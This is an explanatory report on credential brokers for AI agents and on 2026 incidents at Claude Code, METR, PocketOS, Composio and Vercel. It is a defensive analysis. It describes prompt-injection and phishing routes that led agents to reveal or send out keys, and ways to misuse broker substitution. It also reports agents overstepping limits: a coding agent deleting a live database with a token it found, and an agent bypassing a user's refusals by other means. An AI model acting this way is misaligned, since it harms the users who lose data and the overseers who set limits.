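In the simplest case, a programmer downloads a repository to review a proposed change. An attacker has added a hook, a command that runs automatically at a set point, to the repository's Claude Code settings file. Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, so the hook ran before Claude Code asked whether the programmer trusted the project, and answering no could not prevent it.

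Anthropic fixed all three flaws by not reading a project's settings until the user accepts the prompt. It advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet.

A related danger is that a repository might switch off the prompts for the rest of the session. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code now ignores a project file that selects auto mode. If the file selects the mode that bypasses all permission checks, the session starts in Manual mode instead.

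### The phishing exercise of February 2026

The trust prompt also depends on the user not acting for an attacker, even unknowingly. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested this by sending an employee a phishing email that looked like a colleague's ordinary request to run something and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among the prompt's routine setup steps were instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

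Anthropic's defences in the model work by comparing an action with what the user wants, and here the user had given the instruction. With an approval prompt, the same deceived employee would have had to confirm a step in a task they had chosen to run. They might have noticed the credentials file, but the tester study gives little reason to count on it.

The sandbox's limits would have worked because they don't depend on anyone's intentions. A network filter would have blocked the outside address, and a rule against reading the credentials file would have left Claude with no credentials to send. The file rule is safer, since an attacker may find a route through an approved domain, as PromptArmor did with Cowork.

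Anthropic has since made sending secrets to outside services an action that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. That addresses this kind of deception, as long as the classifier recognises what the command does.

### How people judge an agent's requests

Programmers describe themselves as fairly selective reviewers. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Among those who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. They also considered whether the action fitted the task and whether they could undo it.

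These are self-reports, and the testers' 13.6% suggests that they may be generous. Looking harder also doesn't help much when the request leaves out important information. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one project it removes temporary files, and in another it removes the source code and its entire history, but the approval prompt would be identical.

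Their remedy is to run each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and have a model review a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the changes, the system restores the earlier state. In a test where the harm was hidden inside a project's own tools, harmful outcomes fell to 7.8%, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode running on other companies' models instead of Anthropic's, so the comparison doesn't test the actual product. The method can't undo a payment or a sent email, so the researchers cut off network access during the trial run.

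Clear descriptions help, but people still approve actions that merely sound useful. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Each request described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of those out-of-scope actions. While 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

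Another group in Yan's experiment began by writing standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They mostly chose "ask", so they still had to make those decisions later. They saw about 11 prompts, compared with 18 for the people who reviewed everything, but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40%. Cutting the number of prompts doesn't appear to be enough to improve judgement, although Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, and 18 actions may be too few to tire anyone.

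A refusal can also be ambiguous, because refusing one command doesn't specify whether the agent may pursue the same result by other means. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that after he turned down several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit he had meant to set.

### Which actions to send to a person

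Human approval is most useful for actions that are rare, consequential and easy for the reviewer to understand. Shell commands usually don't meet all three conditions. They are frequent, most do no lasting damage, and even an expert may not be able to tell from the text what a command will do. A sandbox and good backups are a better defence against most of them. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems customers depend on.

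The shop might let the refund agent issue small refunds up to a daily limit and send any refund above £500 to a member of staff for approval. Refunds that large would be uncommon, and the money would be hard to recover. The reviewer could compare the amount with the order and the customer's complaint without knowing anything about code. The approval should cover only the refund shown on the screen. It should also come from someone other than the employee who instructed the agent, since anyone who deceived that employee would otherwise get the approval too.

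## The CB4A proposal for a credential broker

In March 2026 an attacker found a web dashboard that a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was using to run agents. The attacker asked one of the agents for the API key it used to reach its model provider, and the agent revealed it. According to METR (2026), the attacker then used the key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000, which the provider had given METR for free.

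The researcher had deliberately put the dashboard on the public internet, behind a Google sign-in. But an AI model had written the application with little human checking, and a flaw in the application silently turned the sign-in off. Engineers call this failing open, meaning that everyone gets in when the check breaks. METR suspects that the attacker was searching lists of newly registered websites for names connected with AI. Once in, the attacker also added an SSH key to the server, which let them log in again later.

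METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use enormous numbers of tokens and produce many spurious errors. The key also had no spending limit, and there was no way to set one at the time. The key gave access only to public models, and METR found no sign that the attacker had obtained anything else.

There is a market for such keys. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that Google's analysts found a criminal server holding more than 23,800 secrets, including keys for AI services. The average advertised price of an AI account more than doubled during 2026.

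METR's agent could give away its key because it could read the key. A credential broker prevents the agent from reading the key, either by adding it to requests after they leave the agent or by giving the agent a short-lived token instead. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) describes both methods and builds a larger design around the short-lived token.

CB4A is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is not a standard itself, and no IETF group has adopted it. Hartman is its only author. The IETF's page lists one version, dated 29 March 2026, which expires on 30 September. The document reads like an early draft in places. For example, the abstract refers to ten threats, but the appendix lists eleven.

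CB4A also has competition. Hartman counts more than 20 individual proposals at the IETF on agent identity and authorisation. A later proposal, *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026), would also hide users' OAuth tokens from agents.

### A proxy that fills in the key

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in small virtual machines on the user's computer. It includes a broker that adds keys to outgoing requests, much as Claude Code's masking does. Suppose the shop runs its refund agent in one of these sandboxes. Docker has no built-in support for Stripe, so the shop registers its Stripe key as a "custom secret", a feature that Docker's *Manage credentials* still describes as experimental. The real key goes into the host computer's keychain, along with the domain it is for and the request header that should carry it. Inside the sandbox, the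 agent's software gets a random placeholder instead of the key.

Docker's *Architecture* describes how a proxy adds the real key to an agent's request. When the agent decides to refund the kettle, its software writes an ordinary request to Stripe, with the placeholder in the header. The request leaves the virtual machine and reaches the proxy on the host. The proxy checks that the network policy allows Stripe's domain, fetches the real key, which the agent never has, and writes it over the placeholder. Stripe issues the refund, and its response returns through the proxy.

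An outside test published by DZone found that this worked in practice. The agent made authenticated requests for a whole session, and a search of its environment found no keys. With such a proxy, METR's attacker would have got a useless string from the agent.

The method's safety depends on where the proxy substitutes the real key for the placeholder. Docker's proxy does this only in requests to the domains the shop has listed, so an agent that sends the placeholder to an attacker's website does not reveal the key. The proxy also changes only the chosen headers, never the body of the request. If it changed the body, an attacker could plant instructions in an email for the agent to save the placeholder as a note on a customer's record in Stripe. The proxy would replace the placeholder with the real key, Stripe would store the note, and the agent could read the key back.

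Agent Vault, an open-source broker from Infisical, may be vulnerable to this trick. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* says that Agent Vault replaces the placeholder "wherever it appears in the outbound request". This means the broker doesn't need to know where each service expects its key. But if "wherever" includes the body, an agent could post the placeholder in a public GitHub comment and the broker would publish the real token.

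A service can also return a key by accident, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers. Docker's proxy looks for custom secrets in responses and masks them, even in several common encodings. Docker warns that this can miss some secrets, such as a key that the service splits across two fields.

### A token that expires

A broker can instead give the agent a real but short-lived credential. It uses the long-lived credential to obtain a narrower, temporary token from the service, and the agent then calls the service directly with that token. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer such tokens for their clouds, and GitHub offers them for code repositories.

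Hartman doesn't list Stripe among these services, but suppose Stripe could issue a token that permits only refunds and expires after 60 seconds. The refund agent asks the broker for permission to create a refund. The broker gets the token from Stripe and passes it to the agent, which sends it to Stripe with the details of the kettle. Once the 60 seconds are up, anyone who has copied the token can no longer use it.

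METR's figures give a rough idea of how much money shorter token lifetimes could save. The attacker consumed $600,000 of credits in three weeks, or about $20 a minute. At that rate, a stolen token that lasted an hour would have cost about $1,200, and one that lasted 60 seconds about $20. These estimates assume that the attacker could not get another token, but METR's attacker could still log in to the server where the agents ran.

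The two methods also differ in what the broker can check. A proxy handles every request, so it could reject any refund above £500. A broker that issues tokens receives only the agent's request for permission to create a refund, and must rely on the service to offer tokens with a suitable limit. But a proxy slows down every call and must parse every service's request format.

Hartman also calls the proxy a single point of failure and says that issuing tokens avoids the problem. That is doubtful when tokens last a minute. CB4A issues no tokens if the policy component, the vault or the audit log is unavailable, so an outage in any of them would soon stop every agent.

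Hartman recommends issuing tokens wherever the service allows it and using a proxy elsewhere. He includes a third option for old systems but discourages it. In this option, the broker gives the agent the long-lived key and schedules its cancellation, so if the cancellation fails, the agent still has a working key.

### The parts of CB4A

The broker must first identify the agent making the request. CB4A uses SPIFFE, an existing standard for identifying software, and SPIRE, the software that implements it. A password would also work, but it would give the agent another long-lived secret to lose. SPIRE checks which machine and process the request comes from, then issues a certificate that names the user and the session. The certificate lasts an hour by default, after which SPIRE repeats the checks. These checks stop another program from posing as the refund agent, but they do not reveal a prompt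 injection, because a hijacked refund agent is still the same process on the same machine.

The agent then sends a signed request that states the service, the action, the permissions, how long they should last and the reason for the request. The broker's automatic checks must ignore the reason, since a hijacked agent could write a convincing one, and Hartman concludes that no risk from invented reasons remains. But when a request needs human approval, the approver also sees the reason, and Yan's experiment suggests that a helpful-sounding one could easily sway them.

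Two separate components handle the request. One, the policy decision point, checks it against the shop's rules and the agent's past behaviour. It approves low-risk requests automatically and sends moderately risky ones to a person, who by default has five minutes to respond. For destructive or administrative actions, the person must also pass a stronger identity check, such as a physical security key. The policy decision point has no access to credentials.

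The credential delivery point has that access but makes no policy decisions. When it receives a signed approval from the policy decision point, it fetches the long-lived credential from a vault, uses it to obtain a short-lived token, and erases the credential from memory.

This split protects the stored keys from bugs in the policy decision point. Such bugs are a real worry because that component reads whatever a hijacked agent sends. Hartman makes the broader claim that "compromise of one does not yield the other." That is true of the keys but misleading about access, because an attacker who controlled the policy decision point and one agent could sign approvals for that agent, and the delivery point would issue the tokens.

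Hartman says such an attacker could obtain only automatic approvals, because a person must still approve riskier requests. But the delivery point acts on the policy decision point's signature, and Hartman does not require it to verify the person's approval separately. Without that check, the attacker could label a payout as low-risk, and no one would be asked to approve it.

CB4A also tries to make its short-lived tokens useless to a thief before they expire. Biometric Update notes that the US standards agency NIST has warned that static keys and long-lived bearer tokens do not prove who is presenting them. CB4A uses DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an existing extension to OAuth, to supply that proof. The agent's software creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key, and gives the public key to the broker, which binds the token to it. The software signs each request with the private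 key, and the service checks the signature as well as the token. Someone who finds the token in a log, or gets the agent to paste it into an email, cannot use it without the private key.

A thief who copies both the token and its private key can still use the token. DPoP works only with services that support it. For other services, CB4A sends the request through its own proxy, which checks the signature and then adds the real credential. DPoP is not part of the minimum version of CB4A, so an organization that installed only that version could still be issuing ordinary bearer tokens.

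The last part is a set of fake keys, which Hartman calls canary credentials, planted where an attacker would look for real ones. No legitimate task needs them, so any attempt to use one suggests that something is wrong. The broker then cancels the agent's active credentials, isolates its sessions and alerts the security team. METR's attacker might have triggered this response on the first day if the agent had revealed a decoy key and the attacker had tried it.

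An agent's use of a decoy is a less clear sign of an attack than the "unambiguous indicator of compromise" Hartman describes in his article for SANS. Claude sometimes uses credentials it happens to find, as Anthropic's examples of its overeager actions showed, so a decoy may catch an agent that nobody has attacked. That is still useful to know, but a decoy won't catch an attacker who only asks the agent to do its usual job.

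### What a hijacked agent can still do

Bhinder (2026) explains in *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential* why the company TRM Labs wanted to use Agent Vault for its internal agents. If someone compromises an agent, Bhinder writes, "a placeholder is all an attacker gets". The attacker can take away only the placeholder, but while they control the agent, the broker will still replace it with a valid credential whenever the agent makes a request that the rules allow.

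Docker Sandboxes is a good example of this. By default, it lets the sandbox use the host's SSH agent, a program unrelated to AI that keeps private keys and signs data with them on request. Docker's *Isolation layers* notes that the private keys stay on the host, but any process in the sandbox can ask the SSH agent to authenticate or sign something. An injected instruction could therefore get code changes signed in the user's name without anyone stealing the key.

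Hartman's own example shows the same problem with short-lived tokens. An agent reads performance data from Amazon's cloud, queries a database, opens a support ticket and sends a message to the staff on duty. It gets a separate token for each step, and the first lasts 60 seconds. Hartman argues that an attacker who compromises the agent during the first step gets one read-only token and cannot reach the other three services, because their credentials "do not exist yet".

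This is right about an attacker who has only copied the token, but one who has hijacked the agent can get it to request the second token, and then the third. The agent normally makes all of these requests, so the broker may well approve them automatically.

CB4A checks for unusual behaviour by comparing requests with the agent's history and looking for mismatches between the agent and its task, as well as suspicious combinations across several agents. These checks might catch 400 refunds issued at three in the morning, but they are unlikely to catch a single refund for a working kettle.

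A short lifetime also does little to limit the damage a powerful token can do. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes an incident on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a routine task in a test environment. According to Notebookcheck, it hit a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an API token, found one with full authority over the account, and used it to delete the company's live database and backups in a single call.

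Even if that token had been valid for only five minutes, the agent would have had more than thirty times as long as it needed. A token that could not delete live data would have helped. Access gained with an administrator token can also continue after the token expires if someone uses it to create a new account or a permanent key. METR's attacker took a similar precaution by adding an SSH key to the server.

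The PocketOS case also shows why a broker is not much use if the agent can find other credentials. Hartman warns that an agent may find them in a configuration file or in the memory of another program. Programmers often keep keys in .env files, and Docker warns that an agent can read any of these in the project folder, even if Docker has made the folder read-only.

Hartman proposes blocking agents from reaching services except through the broker's controls. This works well with a proxy, but less well with his preferred method, in which the agent calls the service directly. With the direct method, the shop would need a separate filter on the agent's outbound traffic to check that each request carried a token from the broker. Hartman suggests such a filter too, but it brings back the extra component that issuing tokens was supposed to avoid.

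### When an attacker takes over the broker

Hartman sets out what an attacker would gain from each part of the system.

| Component the attacker controls | What the attacker gains, according to Hartman |
| --- | --- |
| The agent | The agent's identity, until its certificate expires |
| SPIRE | The ability to request tokens, but not to approve them |
| Policy decision point | Approval decisions, but no credentials |
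| Credential delivery point | Active credentials, within the vault's access rules |

The takeover of the credential delivery point is the only one of the draft's eleven threats that Hartman rates as critical. This component must read a long-lived credential to use it, so an attacker who controls the component can read the credential too. As safeguards, Hartman proposes erasing each credential immediately after use, running the component with few network connections and no command line, and keeping the audit log elsewhere. He accepts that the credential will still be in memory briefly, and calls this risk "irreducible".

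An attack on the delivery point seems to put more at risk than the credentials in use at that moment. An attacker who could only briefly read its memory would see just those credentials, but one who controlled it could request more from the vault, as it routinely does. The vault's access rules might slow this down, and decoys in the vault might expose an attacker who copied everything. But the rules can't be very strict, because the delivery point needs access to the credentials of every agent it serves.

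Hartman also lists the separate policy decision point as a safeguard here because the delivery point cannot approve requests. That separation offers little protection in this case, since an attacker who has the shop's Stripe key can call Stripe directly and no longer needs the broker's approval.

Hartman bases part of his case for CB4A on a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a widely used model gateway. He argues that when long-lived credentials are concentrated in a single process, "compromise of that process yields catastrophic access". This is a good reason to take keys away from agents, but the same risk applies to CB4A's own delivery point.

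The broker's code therefore has to be unusually reliable. Bhinder warns that a bug could leak the key, insert the wrong secret or make the broker fail open, as METR's dashboard did. TRM Labs keeps its secrets in a vault that Agent Vault did not support, so Bhinder had Claude Opus 4.8 add support for it. Bhinder wrote the acceptance tests first, ran the feature against a real vault after every significant change, and had other AI agents review the code on the assumption that it was wrong. One of the problems the reviewers found was that the broker never checked whether its own login token for the vault was valid. This is a careful process, although we have only Bhinder's account of it, and it still did not catch the token problem until the review stage.

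### Where to run the broker

Hartman says CB4A can run entirely on one computer. A home user would run SPIRE, the policy decision point and a single program that combines the delivery point with access to the vault. He says the trust model is identical to that of a large company with separate servers.

If the policy decision point, the delivery point and the vault all run on one computer, an attacker who takes full control of it would get all three, because they could read the memory of every program on it. Hartman's list of threats includes an agent that reads a credential from the memory of another application on the same host.

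Infisical advises running the agent and the broker on separate machines. It says it would have liked two containers on one machine to be enough, but a single exploit of their shared kernel "voids the entire threat model". Infisical is promoting a product and admits it is "probably biased" about broker design, but this advice makes its product harder to install. The escape from Cowork's virtual machine also shows that kernel flaws are a practical concern.

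In the METR theft, the attacker could log in to the server where the agents ran. If METR had kept a broker on that server, the attacker might have been able to read the real key from the broker's files or memory. If the broker had been on another machine, the attacker could have made requests through it, but only until METR shut the server down or cut off its access.

Infisical adds that the broker should accept connections only from the private network where the agents run. Otherwise, anyone on the internet might be able to make authenticated calls through it. The broker should also be close to the agents, because an agent can make hundreds of calls in a row and the delays add up.

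Docker's arrangement falls in between. The agent and the broker share a computer, but the agent's virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel alone would not expose the broker. If the agent escaped to the host, the danger would depend partly on where Docker stored the keys. On a Mac or Windows computer, they are in the system's password store. On a Linux server without a password store, Docker saves them in an ordinary file, and any program that can read the file can retrieve them.

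Running the broker on a separate machine protects it from the agent but doesn't reduce the number of credentials the broker holds. Infisical favours one central broker that can serve many agents. Hartman goes further, suggesting that a security company could run CB4A as a service for many customers, with the policy decision point, the delivery point and the vault on its own servers. He acknowledges that customers would depend on the provider to protect their credentials and keep them separate from other customers' credentials. A breach of such a provider could affect many companies at once, as happened when Composio was breached in May 2026.

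## The Composio breach of May 2026

Composio runs a hosted credential broker, much like the one Hartman suggests a security company could offer, and advertises connections to more than 1,000 apps. Many of its customers build agents for other people. Suppose the shop buys its refund agent from a software company that uses Composio. A shop employee follows a link, signs in to Google and approves access to the support mailbox. Composio stores the resulting tokens. Whenever the agent needs to read an email, the software company's server sends a request to Composio, which attaches the token and calls Gmail. In *Keeping API tokens out of the LLM context*, Composio promises developers that with this method "your code never handles raw credentials".

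A "connection" is Composio's term for a stored link between a user and a service. Many connections use OAuth tokens, but Composio's *Importing existing connections* explains that customers can also supply their users' API keys, bearer tokens, or usernames and passwords.

The software company also has a Composio API key, which its server uses to identify itself to Composio. The server specifies which user it is acting for, so someone who steals that one key may be able to act through the connections of every shop the company serves.

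### From a monitoring agent to the tool sandbox

On 21 May 2026, Composio disclosed that an attacker had entered its internal systems. Most of what is public about the attack comes from a bulletin by Composio (2026), which outlines four steps but gives little detail about how they worked.

The attacker first got into an internal agent that monitored Composio's infrastructure and reported failures in its connectors, the software that links Composio to outside services. Composio says the attacker tried many combinations of exploits, using attack patterns generated by a language model. Because the agent reported failures, it probably read error messages, and text in these from customers or outside services could have contained a prompt injection. Composio hasn't said whether the attacker got in this way.

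The sign-in method may have been the weak point. Some of Composio's auxiliary systems used magic links, one-time sign-in links sent by email, and the attacker used some employees' Gmail OAuth tokens to pass this check. Kapoor (2026), in *The Composio Breach*, infers that this was the first step in the attack and gave the attacker access to the monitoring agent. Composio says only that the attacker used this method from its staging system, a test version of its service, so the attacker may already have been inside. In either case, the sign-in check and the employee's mailbox depended on the same token.

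This also affects the shop, even though its refund agent's Gmail token can only read messages. If the shop uses the support address to sign in to another service by magic link, anyone with that token can request a link, read it and sign in.

In the second step, the attacker used the monitoring agent to get elevated access to the automated systems that repair connectors. Monitoring mostly requires read access, while repair requires write access. A boundary between the two should have let the attacker see failures but not change anything. Composio had evidently connected them so closely that control of one led to control of the other. It could have restricted the monitoring agent to sending reports in a fixed format and had the repair systems determine independently what to do. That would have made automatic repair less flexible, and a false report might still have triggered a harmful repair.

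The attacker then registered malicious tool definitions in the environment where Composio runs its tools. A tool definition tells the system what an action does and how to carry it out. NHIMG's *composio breach shows internal automation can become the attack path* argues that registering a tool should require explicit approval and a check of where the definition came from. An approval gate would have fit well here, because a reviewer can compare a new definition with the old one before it affects any customer. But the gate would have had to be outside the repair systems, or the attacker could have approved the changes too.

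The malicious definitions finally let the attacker run arbitrary code in the tool sandbox. Ideally, that code could have reached at most the credential for the current call. Composio doesn't explain how the attacker got from the sandbox to thousands of users' tokens. It may have been possible because a broker has to bring its tools and credentials together somewhere in its system. Composio's *Two questions every security review asks us*, which describes its later practice, says tokens stay encrypted in storage and Composio decrypts them "only in the execution path, for the duration of a call". This protects the tokens if someone steals a copy of the database, but it helps much less if someone can run code where the calls take place.

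Composio describes the attacker as highly skilled, very fast and probably assisted by advanced AI. That may be true, although a breached company has an obvious reason to say so. The attacker's skill doesn't explain why someone could get from a fault-reporting tool to changing what ran in production.

### Confirmed leaks and possible exposure

Composio published a count of the leaked connections for each service, marking those that were its own test accounts.

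| Credentials | Number | What Composio established |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub connections | 5,001 | Leaked |
| Gmail connections | 12 | Leaked |
| Connections to other services | 29, including 19 test accounts | Leaked |
| Composio API keys in an auxiliary cache | 5,241 | The attacker "likely had access" to the cache |
| Other stored credentials | Not stated | Possible exposure |

Composio says the 5,042 leaked connections were about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies a total of between 1.4 and 2 million. That share is small, but it counts only the connections known to have leaked and doesn't measure how many the attacker could have reached. Composio later added to its bulletin that beyond the listed connections "the impact is not known". Kapoor's subtitle for the breach, "One token, 10,242 doors", adds the 5,001 GitHub tokens to the 5,241 cached keys. Kapoor writes that the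 attackers exfiltrated both, but Composio has confirmed this only for the GitHub tokens.

Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) describes the uncertainty from a customer's perspective. Hyperagent, an agent platform, heard late on 21 May that the breach had affected a small number of its users' GitHub tokens. Two days later, its own investigation found other unusual activity in its Composio account. By then, Composio's investigation indicated that the attacker might have reached the other tokens Composio stored, but the company could not confirm this or rule it out.

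The time of the attack is uncertain. Composio advised customers to check their GitHub activity between 1:05 and 9:15 a.m. Pacific time on 21 May, but Hyperagent gives a possible exposure window that began about two hours earlier.

GitHub accounts for 99% of the leaked connections, which is hard to explain if the attacker copied stored tokens indiscriminately. The attacker may have searched for GitHub tokens because source code is valuable. Or a malicious definition for a GitHub tool may have collected tokens as customers' agents used them, in which case encrypting the stored tokens would have made no difference. Composio replaced its encryption keys during the response, so it evidently thought the attacker might have obtained the old keys too.

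Depending on its scopes, a GitHub token can give access to private code and to the automated workflows that build and release software. Composio hasn't said what the attacker did with the tokens. One of them was Composio's own and gave access to its production codebase, so the attacker could have studied that code for further weaknesses while the company was still responding. Composio obfuscated the code, beginning with its authentication systems, and took its dashboard offline to do so.

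### The keys in the cache

A cache stores recently used data so that a system doesn't have to fetch it again. A broker that receives many requests a second may cache customers' keys to avoid querying its main database each time. The copies are then outside whatever encryption, access rules and logging protect that database. Engineers tend to think of caches in terms of speed, so they can easily leave them out of a security diagram that includes the vault.

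Composio's auxiliary cache held 5,241 Composio API keys during the breach. Composio doesn't say what the cache was for. It says a small number of users were affected through specific API keys, but doesn't say whether those keys came from the cache.

A stolen Composio key may sometimes have exposed users' tokens, as well as allowing calls through the broker. Customers can connect their users through Composio's OAuth application or their own. On 22 April, a month before the breach, Composio (2026) announced that its API would always redact the tokens of connections made through Composio's application. For connections made through a customer's own application, redaction still depended on a project setting. In a project with that setting off, someone with the customer's Composio key could apparently have requested users' tokens and used them directly, without the broker.

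Instead of keeping usable copies of its own API keys, Composio could have stored a hash of each key, the output of a function that is impractical to reverse. When a request arrives, the broker hashes the key and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who copies the hashes cannot use them to make requests. Composio says it now stores its API keys this way. The same method can't protect a user's Gmail token, because Composio has to present the original to Google.

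### Revocation and the outages it caused

Composio revoked the connections it knew had leaked, and then every user's GitHub token as a precaution. It also revoked the 5,241 keys from the cache and acknowledged that this might have caused downtime for customers' live products.

Early on Saturday 23 May, Composio gave all customers until 11 p.m. that day to replace their API keys, and warned that their products would stop working otherwise. It then began deleting every key created before 11 p.m. on 22 May. To make stolen keys harder to use, it also restricted existing keys to the network addresses each customer had used in the two weeks before the incident. Valid keys could therefore stop working for customers whose addresses had changed or who were using a VPN.

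By the next day, Composio had revoked the OAuth tokens it could for about 100 services. Users of those services had to sign in again before their agents could work. Composio had few ways to revoke the API keys that users had supplied, and listed only a handful of services where it had done so, including Vercel and Cloudflare. It asked more than 50 providers to find and revoke exposed credentials themselves.

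Some customers stopped using the broker, at least for a time. Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation* reports that Composio first indicated Hatz was unaffected, then late on 23 May recommended that all users replace their keys and reset their connections. Hatz switched off its Composio integrations. It listed 14 affected services and had no official replacement for six of them, including Gmail and Google Calendar. For those six it suggested Zapier or Make, which are also intermediaries that connect to users' accounts.

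Mintlify, which makes documentation software, also ended its Composio integrations. The breach put at risk credentials that Mintlify's customers had connected to its Slack agent and workflow product. Composio had none of their GitHub or GitLab tokens, because Mintlify had always handled those connections in-house. That is an improvement only if Mintlify protects the tokens well, but an attacker who took over Mintlify would get only the tokens of Mintlify's customers.

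### Why deleting a connection is not enough

When a user deletes a connection in Composio, Composio removes its copy of the token. GitHub or Google, which controls whether the token works, is not notified of the deletion, so a stolen copy remains valid.

Composio's *Changelog* confirms that deleting an account connection, or even a whole project, does not revoke its tokens at the provider. Composio offers a separate revoke function and tells developers to call it before deleting anything, because Composio needs its copy of the token to ask the provider to cancel it. Hurriedly deleting every connection after a breach may therefore make recovery harder. Hyperagent similarly warned its users that disconnecting a service on its integrations page would leave the access active at the provider.

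Composio's bulletin recommended deleting all connections that used API keys, which for a time could have misled customers on this point. On 24 May, Composio added answers to common questions, including "Rotate, don't just delete." Rotating a key means creating a new one at the provider and cancelling the old one. Neither Composio nor Hyperagent could do this for most of the API keys that users had entered by hand, so users had to rotate those keys themselves at each service.

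Calling the revoke function doesn't guarantee that a token is revoked either. Composio describes the function as best-effort, since some providers don't let software revoke tokens, and others allow it only for the access token, not the longer-lasting refresh token. The function reports which tokens the provider cancelled, and a developer has to check that report.

Composio put the share of connections it couldn't revoke at under 5%. If that is a share of all its active connections, the number could still be in the tens of thousands, many more than the confirmed leaks. Composio gives the example of Google, which refuses to revoke some tokens when a company's administrator approved the application for its staff, or when someone has deleted or disabled the OAuth application that obtained them. The tokens still pass validation. A customer who reacts to a breach by deleting its OAuth application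 could lose the normal way to cancel them.

Even complete revocation only prevents further use. It can't retrieve code the attacker downloaded or remove a way back in, such as the SSH key that METR's attacker added, so Composio also published 24 network addresses linked to the attacker and advised customers to search their logs for them. Short-lived tokens would have reduced the dependence on revocation, but a broker also has to keep refresh tokens for its users' agents to work without repeated sign-ins.

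### Which changes would have limited the breach

During the response, Composio announced three product changes. Customers would be able to restrict their API keys to chosen network addresses and hold their own encryption keys, and API keys would be visible only at creation.

Composio has since released the address restrictions. They would have made a Composio key from the cache much less useful on the attacker's own computers, but would not have stopped code from running inside Composio or someone from using a stolen GitHub token directly with GitHub.

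The second change also appears to be in place. Composio says customers see each API key once and that it keeps "no recoverable copy". Showing a key only once wouldn't have protected the cache, because a key that no longer appears in the dashboard can still be in a server's memory. Storing only hashes, in the cache too, could have made the 5,241 keys useless to the attacker, and Composio might not have had to revoke them and interrupt customers' products.

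Whether customer-held encryption keys would have helped depends on where Composio decrypts the tokens. If a customer holds the key but Composio's servers still decrypt each token during a call, an attacker who controls those servers can collect tokens as agents use them. After learning of the breach, the customer could stop further decryption to protect tokens the attacker hadn't yet collected.

The version Composio now says it offers goes further. The customer runs a proxy in its own cloud, and keys in the customer's own key management system encrypt the credentials. If the credentials are decrypted only in that proxy, an attacker in Composio's tool sandbox would have no readable tokens to copy, but might still be able to misuse the credentials by sending requests that the proxy would accept as genuine. In autumn 2026, Composio's *Changelog* listed support for "customer-managed keyring transfer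 keys" in its developer software, which suggests the feature exists in some form. The entry does not show how many customers use it, and those who don't still depend on Composio's keys.

Other changes more directly limit what someone can do with a stolen Composio key. Composio now redacts tokens in API responses whichever OAuth application a customer uses, so someone with a key should no longer be able to download users' tokens. Customers must also enable proxy execution for each key before its holder can use it to send almost any request through a connection. Composio later added keys with narrower permissions, such as read-only keys, and an approval step before chosen tools run. An approval step for customers' agents would probably not have stopped this attacker, who changed the tools themselves from inside.

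None of the three announced changes would have stopped the attacker from moving from the monitoring agent to the repair systems, or from registering a malicious tool. Composio may have fixed these weaknesses without describing the work. It temporarily removed some auxiliary systems and advised other companies to disable magic links on their own auxiliary systems. But its customers can't tell from what it has disclosed whether an automated system can still change the tools that handle their users' credentials.

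A final report could answer that question, but Composio does not appear to have published one. It published reports on two earlier incidents, in February and April 2026, within a week of each. In mid-June, the May bulletin was still the only post about this breach in Composio's company news. The bulletin, whose last recorded update is from 27 May, still describes the investigation as ongoing.

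## Account tokens stolen from Context.ai and Salesloft Drift

Composio's customers had chosen to use Composio, but Vercel, which hosts websites and other software for developers, was not a customer of Context.ai, a company that makes AI agents for office work. However, at least one Vercel employee had signed up for a Context.ai product with a work account. By April 2026 an attacker had used that connection to get into Vercel's internal systems and read secrets belonging to Vercel's customers.

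If the shop had run its refund agent on Vercel and stored its Stripe key there, attackers could have stolen the key because a Vercel employee had once tried an office tool from a supplier the shop had never heard of.

### From an office suite to customers' secrets

Context.ai launched its AI Office Suite in June 2025. The suite's agents made documents and spreadsheets and could also act in a user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says the Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Agarwal's *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* (2026) explains that an application keeps the tokens for such a grant on its own servers. Context.ai therefore held working tokens for an account in Vercel's Google Workspace, the version of Google's services that organisations use.

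In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its systems on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, told one customer that the intrusion had affected them, and shut down the AWS systems and the Office Suite. It learned only in April, partly from information Vercel provided, that the intruder had probably also copied some users' OAuth tokens.

According to Vercel's incident bulletin (2026), the attacker next took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into a Vercel environment. The attacker then listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings that a hosting platform passes to a program. Developers often use them for database passwords and API keys.

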